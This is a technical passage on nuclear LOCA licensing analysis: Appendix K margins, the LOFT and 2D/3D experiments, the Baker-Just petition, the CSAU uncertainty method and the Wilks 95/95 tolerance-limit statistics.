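The PCT fell by 980°F, to about 1220°F, which is too cool for the cladding to burst or oxidize. In another calculation, lowering the peak power to a level that still permitted full-power operation but left the operators less flexibility reduced the PCT by a further 100°F.

Part of the 980°F margin comes from assuming a milder accident. If the main pipe broke in two and some of the pumps failed, the plant would not have all of that margin. Kessler and Fader also reused the licensing programs, so any error in the physics they left unchanged would affect both results. They gave no statistical confidence level for their assumptions or results.

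A later study, *Determination of Appendix K Conservatisms for Westinghouse Pressurized Water Reactors Using TRAC-PD2/MOD1* (Rohatgi, Yuelys-Miksis and Saha, 1987), separated the effects of the accident conditions from those of the model's physics. It analysed a complete cold-leg break in a four-loop plant using TRAC, a realistic code from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and compared three TRAC results with Westinghouse's licensing calculation. The temperatures below are converted from kelvins, and the Westinghouse figure is derived from the total margin the study reported.

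| Code | Accident conditions | PCT |
|---|---|---|
| TRAC | Realistic | 981°F |
| TRAC | Licensing, without locked pump rotors | 1470°F |
| TRAC | Licensing, with locked pump rotors | 1616°F |
| Westinghouse licensing model | Licensing | 2175°F |

The total margin was 663 K, or about 1190°F. Pessimistic conditions accounted for 635°F of it, including 146°F from the locked rotors. Rohatgi and colleagues attributed the remaining 559°F to conservative physical models.

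The 559°F figure is less certain than it looks because it reflects every difference between the two codes, including any errors in TRAC. If TRAC's temperatures are too low, the margin looks too large by the same amount. Boyack and colleagues found that a newer version of TRAC misapplied a heat-transfer formula, and they added an average of 160°F to its late reflood peak to compensate. An error of that size would account for more than a quarter of the 559°F. The split between conditions and physics also depends on which is changed first. The pessimistic conditions added 635°F in TRAC, but they might have added more in the hotter Westinghouse model, where the steam reaction is faster.

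### Margins supported by experiments

The best direct evidence came from the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a 50-megawatt reactor built as a scaled-down version of a four-loop commercial plant. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes a series of large-break tests that became progressively harsher. In the first test with a nuclear core, the coolant pumps ran throughout. Later tests used higher power densities, and in some the experimenters stopped the pumps when the break opened. They also weakened the emergency cooling, for example by leaving out the water injected into the broken loop. The measured cladding temperatures stayed well below the licensing limit.

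In several of the tests, water cooled or quenched the cladding during blowdown, which nobody had observed before. The flow out of the break falls once the escaping water starts to boil there, and if the pumps are still turning, water moves back through the core. This early cooling removed a large part of the stored heat and could shorten the time to the final quench by about 30 percent. The tests showed that Appendix K's ban on modeling renewed nucleate boiling was pessimistic. The experimenters could prevent the early quench only by tripping the pumps at the moment of the break and disconnecting them from their flywheels. They expected that preventing it in a commercial plant would take similarly extreme conditions.

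These results were open to doubt because the thermocouples on the outside of the cladding could act as cooling fins. Separate experiments confirmed that the early quench was real, but they also showed that the thermocouples lowered the blowdown peak by delaying the formation of a vapour film, and made rods quench faster in reflood. Some of the measured temperatures were therefore lower than they would have been on bare rods.

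Modro and colleagues report that recent calculations reproduced the flow of water and steam in the LOFT experiments relatively well, but not the cladding temperatures during blowdown. The experiments therefore support the claim that Appendix K was pessimistic about this phase, but they give less support to the exact margin that any code calculated.

LOFT was much smaller than a commercial reactor, and ECCS bypass depends heavily on size. The 2D/3D programme, which Germany, Japan and the United States ran jointly at a cost of about $500 million, tested bypass at full scale. The German facility had a full-size gap between the vessel wall and the core, but used injected steam and water in place of hot fuel. Damerell and Simons (1993), in *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program*, report that almost all the emergency water injected next to the broken pipe escaped, but most of the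 water injected farther away reached the bottom of the vessel. The bottom of the vessel filled before the pressure had finished falling, which eliminates a potential heat-up of 100 K (180°F) during refill.

The programme also found an effect that made the accident slightly worse. Late in reflood, boiling on the vessel wall and droplets carried away by steam can lower the water level in the gap by up to a metre. Less water then flows into the core, which raises PCT by an estimated 15 K (27°F). Both temperature figures were inferred from the behaviour of the water, because this facility had no fuel to measure.

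Without the full-scale tests, analysts could have misjudged the direction of TRAC's error. Boyack and colleagues report that the code predicted too much water reaching the bottom of small vessels but too little reaching the bottom of a full-size one. From the small tests alone, analysts would have concluded that TRAC was optimistic about bypass, when it was pessimistic at full size. One critic of the 1988 revision objected that the NRC was changing the rule before it had the full-scale data. The NRC replied in the Federal Register that one full-scale test was already complete and had shown more margin than expected from the small tests.

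Experiments thus confirmed that two important assumptions were pessimistic: the loss of all bypassed water and the ban on renewed nucleate boiling during blowdown. No experiment measured the full 700, 980 or 1190°F, because each figure is a difference between calculations. The evidence for a large margin is strong, since different codes and tests support it, but the size of the margin for a particular plant is much less certain.

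### A formula that overstated cooling

A model can have a large total margin and still contain errors that lower the temperature it calculates. The NRC accepted this in 1988 when it let owners of approved models keep the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, which can overstate cooling through a vapour film. One commenter wanted the correlation verified further and then phased out. The NRC replied that it could not justify making owners revise their models and repeat their analyses.

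The permission lapses once the calculated PCT has fallen by a net 50°F, because a lower calculated temperature may let an owner raise the peak power. According to the Federal Register notice, raising the peak power with a known error of this kind in the analysis is unacceptable.

A separate rule requires owners to report changes and errors within 30 days if the sizes of all the temperature changes, added together regardless of direction, exceed 50°F. Suppose one correction raises PCT by 40°F and another lowers it by 45°F. The owner must report them because the sum is 85°F, but may keep using Dougall-Rohsenow because the net reduction is only 5°F. One commenter asked the NRC to let errors cancel in the reporting rule too. The NRC refused, because two serious errors in opposite directions could then go unreported. It also regarded a major error in either direction as a reason to question the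 whole model. The NRC said it had chosen the 50°F threshold largely by judgement.

The reporting rule is the better safeguard. Under the net rule, an owner could keep the faulty formula while making one change that lowers PCT by 200°F and another that raises it by 160°F. The total margin would shrink by only 40°F, but the owner might have removed the assumption that compensated for the formula. The reporting rule would at least require the owner to report the changes, which would give the NRC a chance to notice the problem.

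The timing of the error also matters. Appendix K lists Dougall-Rohsenow among its rules for blowdown, the phase in which the five assumptions of the 1977 study made little difference. The 700°F of margin in reflood therefore cannot compensate for an error that makes the calculated blowdown peak lower than the true one. Other assumptions must compensate for it, such as high stored heat and the ban on renewed nucleate boiling. The LOFT results suggest that the ban adds considerable margin, so the NRC's decision was probably safe, but the total margin alone would not have justified it.

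### The dispute over Baker-Just

Dougall-Rohsenow was an optional formula, but Appendix K requires the Baker-Just equation. In November 2009 Mark Edward Leyse petitioned the NRC to change the rule, arguing that Baker-Just underestimates how fast cladding oxidizes in an accident. He wanted the NRC to base both the reaction rate and the temperature limit on experiments with whole bundles of fuel rods, and to set a minimum reflooding rate. In June 2010 he filed a related request on behalf of the New England Coalition about the Vermont Yankee plant, and the NRC considered the two together.

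The dispute was about runaway oxidation, which occurs when the steam reaction produces heat faster than a rod can lose it, so the rod gets hotter and the reaction speeds up. Leyse (2010), in *Mark Edward Leyse's Responses to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Notice of Solicitation*, pointed to a LOFT test called LP-FP-2, in which rapid oxidation began when the hottest cladding was between about 2060 and 2240°F. The temperature then rose by 18 to 36°F per second. In the NRC's calculations with the Baker-Just equation, runaway began only above about 2600°F. Leyse reasoned that a conservative equation should predict runaway at too low a temperature, but Baker-Just predicted it at a temperature hundreds of degrees too high.

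Leyse quotes the NRC's earlier case for Baker-Just, which compared it with the more accurate Cathcart-Pawel equation. Cathcart-Pawel gives the same heat output at 2307°F as Baker-Just does at 2200°F, the regulatory limit, so by this measure Baker-Just has a margin of about 107°F at the limit.

The NRC denied both petitions in January 2021 after reviewing more than 200 technical references, and gave its reasons in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* (2021). The staff found no evidence of runaway oxidation below 2200°F under LOCA conditions. Leyse had cited the FLHT-1 test, in which the experimenters failed to stop the temperature rising from about 2200°F, but the staff concluded that excessive heating began only above 2420°F. For LP-FP-2, the staff gave a temperature of 2870°F. That number came from a report of predictions for the experiment, so it is not a direct answer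 to Leyse's argument, which was based on the measurements.

The staff also defended deriving such equations from small samples held at a constant temperature, because otherwise researchers could not tell which temperature had produced which reaction rate. The NRC agreed with Leyse that Cathcart-Pawel is generally not conservative, but said it was accurate enough for realistic models, which is its purpose. In run 9573 of Westinghouse's FLECHT programme, part of a bundle underwent runaway oxidation. The NRC acknowledged that nobody had collected metallurgical data from that part, so nobody can check Baker-Just against it. It did not think this was enough to reject the equation, since several independent studies had found it conservative under LOCA conditions.

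The NRC has the stronger case on the Baker-Just equation. The temperature at which runaway begins depends on how well steam and water cool the rods as well as on the reaction rate. A poorly cooled bundle can therefore run away at a temperature where a well-cooled one would be stable, even if the equation overstates the reaction rate in both. Leyse's examples do not show that the equation gives too low a rate at a given temperature. But they are a good reason not to treat the calculated 2600°F as a general threshold, since the NRC tied that figure to the parameters of its calculations.

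### When errors offset one another

Calling a model conservative overall means that its pessimistic errors outweigh its optimistic ones in the cases someone has checked. This can be good enough for licensing if the checks cover the accidents and plant conditions that matter. But individual parts of the model may still be optimistic, and the balance of errors can change from case to case.

Suppose that pessimistic assumptions about decay heat and bypass raise a model's calculated reflood peak by 400°F, while a faulty cooling formula lowers it by 150°F. If the effects simply add, the calculated peak is 250°F above the true one. For another break, the highest temperature might come during blowdown, when the pessimistic assumptions add only 50°F. If the formula still lowers the peak by 150°F, the result is 100°F too low, so the same model is not conservative for that break.

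The same can happen if an owner changes the fuel or replaces a pessimistic assumption with an accurate one. Correcting one error in a model can make its final result less safe if that error was compensating for another. A margin in PCT also does not guarantee a margin in oxidation, because oxidation also depends on how long the cladding stays hot. The owner would have to repeat the comparison for each acceptance criterion and after each important change, using a realistic calculation whose errors have been measured.

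## The CSAU method and the 1988 rule that allowed realistic analysis

In March 1987, the NRC proposed letting reactor owners replace Appendix K in licensing with the kind of realistic calculations that had exposed its margin. It published the final rule in September 1988, and the rule took effect that October. An owner who chooses this option must show that the model realistically describes how the reactor would behave in a LOCA, and must compare it with relevant experiments. The owner must also assess the uncertainties in the method and its inputs so that the uncertainty of the result can be estimated. With that uncertainty accounted for, the owner must show a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the five acceptance criteria.

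The rule gives no figure for this probability. In the Federal Register notice, the NRC called the 95th percentile adequate, a level it had already accepted in 1983 for a hybrid method that combined realistic models with the required parts of Appendix K. The NRC explained the choice in May 1989 in *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance*, known as Regulatory Guide 1.157. It wanted to be consistent with other calculations of reactor cooling. It had already accepted a 95 percent level for the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, which measures how far the fuel is from the heat flow at which a vapour film would form on it.

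So the 95 percent level came from engineering practice rather than from the risk of a large break. The NRC applied the same level to small breaks, which are more likely. It argued that in a small break, calculation errors matter much less than whether the operators recognize the accident and have working equipment.

Commissioner Asselstine had asked the public whether the rule should also require a fixed amount of extra conservatism. The NRC decided against it because an added margin would defeat the purpose of a realistic calculation. It also admitted that the calculations are too complex to determine the probability with full mathematical rigour. Owners therefore have to state their simplifying assumptions so the NRC can judge whether they are reasonable.

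### What Regulatory Guide 1.157 adds

In the guide, the NRC says that a best-estimate model of a physical process should predict the mean of the experimental data, whereas a conservative model may follow the edge of the data. Suppose that tests of cooling through a vapour film give heat-transfer rates between 80 and 120 units, with a mean of 100. A conservative analyst would use 80, while a best-estimate analyst would use 100 and include the scatter of 20 either way in the uncertainty analysis. The NRC still accepts some conservatism in a best-estimate code if it hardly affects the result, if the analyst can only establish an upper bound, or if the application does not need full realism.

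Some assumptions about the accident remain pessimistic. The owner must still assume the pipe break and the failure of one component, and consider the accident both with and without outside power. But the owner no longer has to combine conditions that could not occur together, such as the peaking factors of fresh fuel and the decay heat of old fuel.

The NRC distinguishes code uncertainty from the overall uncertainty of the calculation. Analysts measure code uncertainty by comparing the code's predictions with experiments. Overall uncertainty also includes uncertainty about the state of the plant before the break, the performance of its equipment and the behaviour of its fuel. Most experiments that simulate a whole LOCA use electrically heated rods, so a code can match them closely even if its models of decay heat or the steam reaction are poor. The owner therefore has to quantify the uncertainties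 in those models separately.

Good agreement on PCT could also come from errors that cancel, so the NRC wants owners to check how well the code predicts other important quantities. For a small break, these include how much water remains in the cooling circuit and where in the vessel it is. The guide also requires tests at different sizes. If the code's predictions become optimistic for a full-size plant, the owner has to improve the code.

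Under the NRC's original guide, an owner who can justify a normal distribution can report the mean plus two standard deviations. The exact 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 170°F, this rule adds 340°F instead of 280°F. The extra 60°F allows for doubt about the shape of the distribution. The NRC did not require a confidence level, but it did ask for more care with the statistics as the result approaches 2200°F. The 95/95 tolerance limit that owners usually report today therefore goes further than the original guide required.

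To save work, owners may analyse the uncertainty of the worst break alone, provided they show that it covers the uncertainty of the other breaks. They may also skip calculating a separate probability for the oxidation and hydrogen criteria if meeting the temperature limit at the 95 percent level gives at least the same assurance that those criteria are met.

### The fourteen steps

In 1988 the NRC had little experience of judging uncertainty estimates for LOCA calculations. Only General Electric had used one, for its SAFER code. The NRC therefore set up a group to develop Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), both to show that such an estimate was feasible and to have an independent method for auditing owners' submissions. The group's members came from the NRC, national laboratories, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a private firm, S. Levy, Inc. Owners were free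 to use methods other than CSAU.

The NRC published the rule before the group had finished. Two panels of reviewers, including the NRC's standing committee of outside advisers, had made generally favourable comments on the method, but both noted that nobody had yet demonstrated it for reflood or for small breaks. Some reviewers doubted that anyone could. The NRC replied that owners did not have to use CSAU, so the rule did not need to wait for it. The following month, Boyack and colleagues presented results that included reflood.

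The method has fourteen steps in three groups. Steps 1 to 6 establish whether the code suits the accident, steps 7 to 10 measure its errors, and steps 11 to 14 work out how uncertain the final temperature is.

1. Specify the accident.
2. Select the plant.
3. Identify the physical processes involved and rank them by importance.
4. Freeze one version of the code.
5. Assemble the documents that describe it.
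6. Check that it can calculate the important processes.
7. Choose the experiments against which to test it, which form the assessment matrix.
8. Divide the plant into the cells that the code will use.
9. Measure the code's errors against the experiments.
10. Determine how those errors change with the size of the facility.
11. Determine how uncertain the state of the reactor is before the accident.
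12. Run plant calculations to find how much each uncertainty affects the result.
13. Combine the uncertainties and add any separate corrections.
14. State the total uncertainty.

The phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) in step 3 keeps the work manageable, since nobody has the resources to quantify the uncertainty of every process in a LOCA. For the demonstration, experts listed the processes in each part of the plant, then ranked them with a formal procedure for combining subjective judgements. They judged six to be important: break flow, the heat stored in the fuel and its response, the flow of steam and water through the pumps, steam binding, ECCS bypass, and gas that does not condense. The ranking determines where later effort goes, so an expert who underrates a process may leave its uncertainty out of the final figure.

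Freezing the code ensures that the analysts apply the same version to the plant that they tested. If somebody improved a formula after step 9, the errors measured in that step would no longer describe the code. The group froze Version 14.3 of TRAC-PF1/MOD1, a successor to the version of TRAC used in the earlier comparisons with Appendix K. The NRC also asked its contractors for a new kind of document on each of its realistic codes, recording where its formulas came from, what data support them, how accurate they are and whether they hold at full size. In step 6, the group used this information to compare the code with the ranking table. It found, for example, that TRAC could follow nitrogen gas through the cooling circuit but had no model of nitrogen dissolved in the water.

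The assessment matrix includes two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one process, such as water running down past rising steam. An integral test reproduces the whole accident in a smaller system, as LOFT did. *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology* (Carlson, 2003) gives the matrix that Framatome, a reactor vendor, later used for its own CSAU-based method. The matrix contained 130 tests from 15 separate-effects facilities and 6 tests from 2 integral facilities. Framatome estimated the code's errors from the separate-effects tests and used the integral tests mainly to check that its corrections for those errors were acceptable.

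CSAU also requires analysts to divide the experiments and the plant into cells in the same way, because a code's results can change with cell size. If an analyst used fine cells for an experiment and coarse ones for the plant, the errors measured in the experiment would not apply to the plant.

Size was the hardest part of the assessment because the integral facilities are all much smaller than a power reactor. The group used TRAC's errors in those facilities to check whether the uncertainty calculated for the full-size plant followed sensible trends and had a plausible magnitude, rather than transferring the errors directly to the plant. It had better evidence for ECCS bypass, because Brookhaven National Laboratory had found the reversal in TRAC's error by comparing the code with tests at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths, one-fifth and full scale. The group bounded the effect of this error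 on PCT and added it as a separate correction in step 13.

### From 184 points to a distribution

For the demonstration, a cold-leg break in a four-loop Westinghouse plant, the group first reduced the number of uncertain inputs. The ranking had picked out the stored heat and response of the fuel, which depend on nine parameters in TRAC. A simpler model of a fuel rod showed which of these needed further study. For the blowdown peak, seven parameters remained:

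- the peaking factor
- the conductance of the gap between pellet and cladding
- the thermal conductivity of the fuel
- the rate of heat transfer from the rod to the coolant
- the break discharge coefficient
- the performance of the pumps in a mixture of steam and water
- the temperature below which the vapour film on the cladding collapses

Some of these ranges came from comparing the code with experiments. Others, such as those for gap conductance and fuel conductivity, reflected how fuel changes over its life and how much newly made fuel varies. The group gave every parameter a uniform distribution, which makes all values within the range equally likely, because it found no evidence in the literature for another shape and a uniform distribution assumes the least prior knowledge. But a uniform distribution also treats values just outside the range as impossible, so the choice of endpoints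 matters a great deal.

Testing every combination of just three values for each of the seven parameters would have taken 3⁷ = 2,187 calculations. The group instead used 184 calculated PCT points. Of these, 22 came from changing one parameter, 98 from changing two, 57 from changing three and 7 from changing four. The group needed many combined changes because parameters can reinforce one another, as decay heat and the steam reaction do.

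The group then fitted response surfaces to these points. A response surface is a simple formula that imitates the code. It might, for example, have this form:

PCT ≈ a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here each x is one of the seven parameters, the b terms give their individual effects, and the c terms cover curvature and interactions between pairs of parameters. A formula of this kind with seven parameters has 36 coefficients. Once the analyst has fitted them, the formula gives a temperature almost instantly, while a TRAC calculation was slow and expensive in 1988.

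In the last stage, the group used Monte Carlo sampling, drawing random values for the parameters 50,000 times and calculating a PCT for each draw with the response surface. For blowdown, the average PCT was 1162°F, and 95 percent of the values were at or below 1447°F.

The 50,000 samples locate the 95th percentile of the response surface precisely, but they add no information about TRAC beyond the original 184 points. None of those points changed more than four parameters at once, whereas each random sample changes all seven. The result therefore depends on the surface being accurate for combinations that TRAC never calculated. Later methods, including Framatome's, avoid this problem by running the code itself with randomly chosen inputs.

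### The separate corrections

The sampling left out five effects, because TRAC could not calculate them properly or because including them would have cost too much. The group estimated each one separately with bounding calculations and called the results biases. It added the same bias to the mean and the 95th percentile. The demonstration considered three temperature peaks, one in blowdown and two in reflood.

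| Temperatures in °F | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from sampling | 1162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1447 | 1399 | 1336 |
| Conditions in the hottest channel | +63 | +25 | −14 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | none | +18 | +18 |
| Wrongly implemented correlation | +47 | +84 | +160 |
| Steam binding at full scale | none | −9 | +106 |
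| ECCS bypass at full scale | none | −34 | −34 |
| Sum of biases | +110 | +84 | +236 |
| Mean with biases | 1272 | 1062 | 994 |
| 95th percentile with biases | 1557 | 1483 | 1572 |

For the second reflood peak, the arithmetic is:

1336 + (160 + 106 + 18 − 14 − 34) = 1336 + 236 = 1572°F

The largest term corrects for TRAC's misapplication of the Forslund-Rohsenow correlation, a heat-transfer formula. The 106°F for steam binding was needed because TRAC did not adequately model how steam carries water out of the core. The bypass correction is negative because TRAC overestimated bypass at full size.

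These corrections changed which peak set the licensing result. Before the group added them, the 95th percentile was 111°F higher for the blowdown peak than for the second reflood peak, and afterwards it was 15°F lower. An engineer who stopped at the sampling would have concluded that the plant should be designed around blowdown, where stored heat matters most. The reflood peak also has a much wider spread, with a 95th percentile from sampling that is 578°F above its mean, compared with 285°F for blowdown.

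Boyack and colleagues note that improving the code could eliminate the two largest biases, which add up to 266°F. The final result would not necessarily fall by that much, because the faults made TRAC's reflood temperatures too low and a corrected version would calculate a hotter core. The result would fall only to the extent that the bounding estimates had exaggerated the faults.

The 1572°F figure therefore combines a percentile for the effects that the group could sample with bounds on some effects that it could not, so it is not strictly a 95th percentile. In this respect, the first full demonstration of a realistic method still relied on conservative analysis. Including the five biases was sensible, because leaving them out would have made the calculation neater but the answer less safe.

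The final figure was 628°F below the regulatory limit. The group calculated only PCT and not the other acceptance criteria, reasoning that the cladding stayed too cool for the steam reaction to begin. But the result was only slightly below the temperature at which the reaction becomes significant, about 1600°F. For a plant with a somewhat higher result, an analyst would have to calculate oxidation and hydrogen too.

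### Harold Lewis's objection

The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, endorsed the completed method in a letter to the agency's chairman, *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty* (1989). One member, the physicist Harold W. Lewis, accepted the letter but thought his colleagues had been too charitable. In added comments, he objected that "sensitivity is not uncertainty".

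Suppose an analyst runs the code and finds that PCT rises by 10°F for every 1 percent drop in gap conductance. This is the sensitivity of PCT to gap conductance. If the conductance is uncertain by 5 percent, PCT is uncertain by 50°F, and if it is uncertain by 30 percent, PCT is uncertain by 300°F. The code's results would be the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot use them to determine which uncertainty is right. Lewis concluded that analysts can learn nothing about uncertainty from sensitivity calculations unless they already know how uncertain the inputs are.

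CSAU was designed to supply that knowledge. Steps 9 to 11 require analysts to establish the ranges from experiments, manufacturing tolerances and plant data before they calculate any sensitivities in step 12. The method's structure therefore answers Lewis, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranges are right. The group used uniform distributions for all its parameters, which suggests that it knew less about them than the final percentile implies.

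Lewis also doubted that experiments could settle the matter. Comparing a code with experiments would normally show how wrong it tends to be, but he pointed out that developers use the same comparisons to improve, or "mature", the code. After several rounds, the code agrees with the experiments partly because developers have adjusted it to do so, and its accuracy in other circumstances is unknown.

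Freezing the code only partly solves this problem, since it prevents later adjustments but cannot undo earlier ones. The full-scale bypass tests address it better, because the group could check TRAC under conditions that the small facilities could not reproduce, and it used the tests to correct its result. But they also support Lewis's point, since the small tests alone would have misled the analysts.

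Lewis wanted to know how likely the real temperature in an accident would be to exceed a calculated one by 100°F, and he thought CSAU contributed little to answering that. The demonstration allows a narrower estimate. If the blowdown results are roughly normally distributed, their mean and 95th percentile imply a standard deviation of about 173°F and a chance of about 28 percent that a temperature is more than 100°F above the mean. But the group built that distribution from seven parameters, their assumed ranges and a fitted surface, so the 28 percent is not the chance in a real accident.

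His colleagues did not answer him directly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called CSAU a practical way to estimate uncertainty, but it emphasized documentation. Any estimate of the uncertainty in PCT combines calculation with expert opinion, so others must be able to audit it. The committee recommended CSAU to the NRC's reviewers as a guide and to plant owners as a model for their own methods.

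Lewis was right about what the 95 percent means, but the committee's argument for an auditable method still holds. A reviewer can challenge the 106°F allowance for steam binding or ask why the experts ranked some process low, whereas an Appendix K result contains no estimate of uncertainty to challenge. Such a review can be thorough. After Framatome submitted its method in August 2001, the NRC sent it 139 formal questions, according to Carlson, and did not approve the method until April 2003.

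## Wilks' formula and the 95/95 tolerance limit

Most BEPU methods developed since the CSAU demonstration do not use response surfaces. The analyst runs the code itself with random inputs, usually a few dozen to a few hundred times, and takes one of the highest results as the licensing value. Wilks' formula gives the number of runs required.

The formula comes from factory quality control. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, traces it to the engineer Walter Shewhart, who wanted limits that would contain a stated share of a factory's products. In 1941 the mathematician Samuel Wilks worked out how to get such limits from a sample without knowing how the measurements are distributed. The German company GRS began applying his method to reactor accidents at the end of the 1980s, and Westinghouse later switched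 to it from response surfaces. As the method spread, regulators began to ask explicitly for a confidence level.

### Why 59 runs are enough

For each run, the analyst draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates one PCT. Let Q be the temperature that separates the lowest 95 percent of all possible results from the highest 5 percent. Nobody knows Q, but each run has a 95 percent chance of landing below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them land below Q is 0.95ⁿ. The largest result is too low only in that case, so it reaches or exceeds Q with probability

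β = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For β to be at least 0.95, 0.95ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. With 58 runs, 0.95ⁿ is 0.0510, which is slightly too high, and with 59 runs it is 0.0485. The largest of 59 results is therefore a 95/95 tolerance limit, and the owner meets the temperature criterion if that limit is no higher than 2200°F.

The number of runs needed to bound Q does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs. Each run varies all of these inputs at once and produces one temperature, which has a 5 percent chance of being above Q whether the code has 7 uncertain inputs or 70. Extra inputs can change Q itself, because they change the distribution of the results. A response surface needs more runs for each extra input, because each one adds coefficients to fit.

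The formula also assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution except that it is continuous, so that ties are negligible. But Q is a percentile of the code's output for input distributions the analyst chose, so if those distributions are wrong, Q can be wrong too.

The analyst also has to decide which accidents the 95 percent refers to. Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, gives the example of an engineer who wants to cover 95 percent of the pipe breaks that might happen in January, and who should therefore sample containment temperatures from that month. Some uncertainties are not sampled. Mendizábal Sanz points out that US rules require owners to analyse the plausible range of break sizes, which treats break size as an interval instead of giving it a probability distribution.

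### Using a lower rank

The analyst can do more runs and use the second or third highest result instead of the highest. The k-th highest result is below Q only if fewer than k runs land above Q. The number of runs above Q follows a binomial distribution, so the confidence is

β = 1 − Σ C(n, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. With 93 runs, the chance that none lands above Q is 0.0085 and the chance that exactly one does is 0.0415. These add up to just under 0.05, so the second highest of 93 results is also a 95/95 tolerance limit. The same sum gives 124 runs for the third highest result and 181 for the fifth.

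All these limits tend to be higher than the 95th percentile. On average, n random results divide the distribution into n + 1 parts of equal probability, so the largest of 59 lies 59/60 of the way up, at the 98.3rd percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured the excess for a normal distribution, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

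| Runs | Result used as the limit | Average percentile | Average value for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 98.3 | 2.31 standard deviations above the mean |
| 93 | Second highest | 97.9 | 2.12 |
| 124 | Third highest | 97.6 | 2.03 |
| 181 | Fifth highest | 97.3 | 1.95 |

### Coverage and confidence

The first number in "95/95" is coverage, the share of all possible results that lie at or below the limit. The second is confidence, the share of repeated analyses in which the limit would achieve at least that coverage. The single limit an analyst gets from 59 results either covers at least 95 percent of the distribution or doesn't, and the confidence level describes how often the procedure produces a limit that does.

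The same 59 runs also support other pairs of coverage and confidence. The largest result covers 98 percent of the distribution with about 70 percent confidence, and 90 percent with 99.8 percent confidence. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, complain that safety analysts accept the 95/95 pair without mentioning the alternatives. The objection is fair about reporting, but a regulator has to fix one pair in advance, because otherwise owners could pick whichever made their result look best.

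Shockling tested the method on 2,725 PCT results from Westinghouse analyses of large breaks, treating them as the complete set of possible outcomes. Their true 95th percentile was 1771°F. In each of 10,000 mock analyses, he then drew a random sample from the set and calculated a 95/95 limit.

| Runs per analysis | Average limit | Average excess over 1771°F | Standard deviation of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
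| 59 | 1921°F | 150°F | 101°F |
| 124 | 1859°F | 88°F | 62°F |
| 181 | 1839°F | 68°F | 46°F |

About 5 percent of the limits were too low at every sample size, as the theory predicts, but with more runs those limits fell short by less. Shockling concluded that regulators and owners should both prefer larger samples, since regulators want to avoid serious underestimates and owners want to avoid overestimates that restrict the plant. A larger sample can still raise an individual owner's limit. This happened in more than 10 percent of the mock analyses when the sample grew from 59 to 124 or 181 runs, because the original 59 happened to contain no very hot cases.

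### A second set of 59 runs

If another analyst repeats the 59 runs with new random inputs, the new maximum has an even chance of being higher than the first, because the two maxima are independent draws from the same distribution. After nine repeats, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one new maximum has exceeded the original.

Pál and Makai regard this as a serious weakness, because a safety analysis should give roughly the same answer when somebody repeats it. They drew 1,000 sets of 59 values from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7. The largest value in a set varied from 22 to 132 across the 1,000 sets. They also warn that a regulator who repeats an owner's calculation has an even chance of finding less margin than the owner reported.

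A higher second maximum does not contradict the first analysis if both are below the regulatory limit. The 95/95 claim is that the result is probably at or above the 95th percentile, which can be true of two quite different numbers. Jyrkama and Pandey, in *Uncertainty, Sample Size and the 95/95 Tolerance Limit*, consider the method most valuable for demonstrating compliance with a limit, because its result may be unrealistically high as an estimate of the temperature. The variability becomes a practical problem when an owner treats the reported maximum as a measurement. If the owner repeats the analysis after a small design change and gets a PCT 80°F lower, the difference may be due to chance alone, since the standard deviation in Shockling's 59-run analyses was 101°F.

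### How often a plant passes

An analysis that uses the highest of 59 results passes only if all 59 are below the regulatory limit. If a fraction q of all possible results exceeds the limit, the chance of passing is (1 − q)⁵⁹. If the analyst plans to use a lower-ranked result instead, the analysis can pass even when a few runs exceed the limit, and the binomial sum gives the chance of passing.

| True share of results above the limit | 59 runs, none above | 93 runs, at most 1 above | 124 runs, at most 2 above | 181 runs, at most 4 above |
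|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| 4% | 9% | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| 6% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The test hardly ever passes a plant with a 6 percent exceedance rate, which falls short of the 95 percent standard. It also fails a plant with a 4 percent rate about nine times out of ten, even though that plant meets the standard. Most of the risk of error therefore falls on the owner, which is reasonable for a safety rule.

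Extra runs help mainly when a plant is well inside the standard. At a true rate of 1 percent, two analysts would reach opposite verdicts 49 percent of the time with 59 runs each, but only about 7 percent of the time with 181 runs each. At a true rate of 4 percent, the same increase raises the chance of passing only from 9 to 15 percent.

Pál and Makai illustrated the 1 percent case with an imaginary device that has 2,500 possible states, 25 of them unsafe. They drew 100 sets of 59 states, and 55 of the sets contained no unsafe state. They call the resulting verdict that the system is safe false. By the 95/95 standard, though, those 55 verdicts are correct, because 99 percent of the states are safe, so their disagreement is with the standard. If a 1 percent chance of violating the limit is unacceptable, the analyst needs to show 99 percent coverage. Showing this with 99 percent confidence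 takes 459 runs that all stay within the limit. When Pál and Makai drew 100 sets of 458 states, only one set contained no unsafe state.

### Several limits at once

A LOCA analysis has to meet numerical limits on oxidation and hydrogen as well as PCT. If the highest PCT and the highest oxidation come from different runs, each maximum leaves out its own small part of the distribution, so the two maxima together may cover less of it than either does alone.

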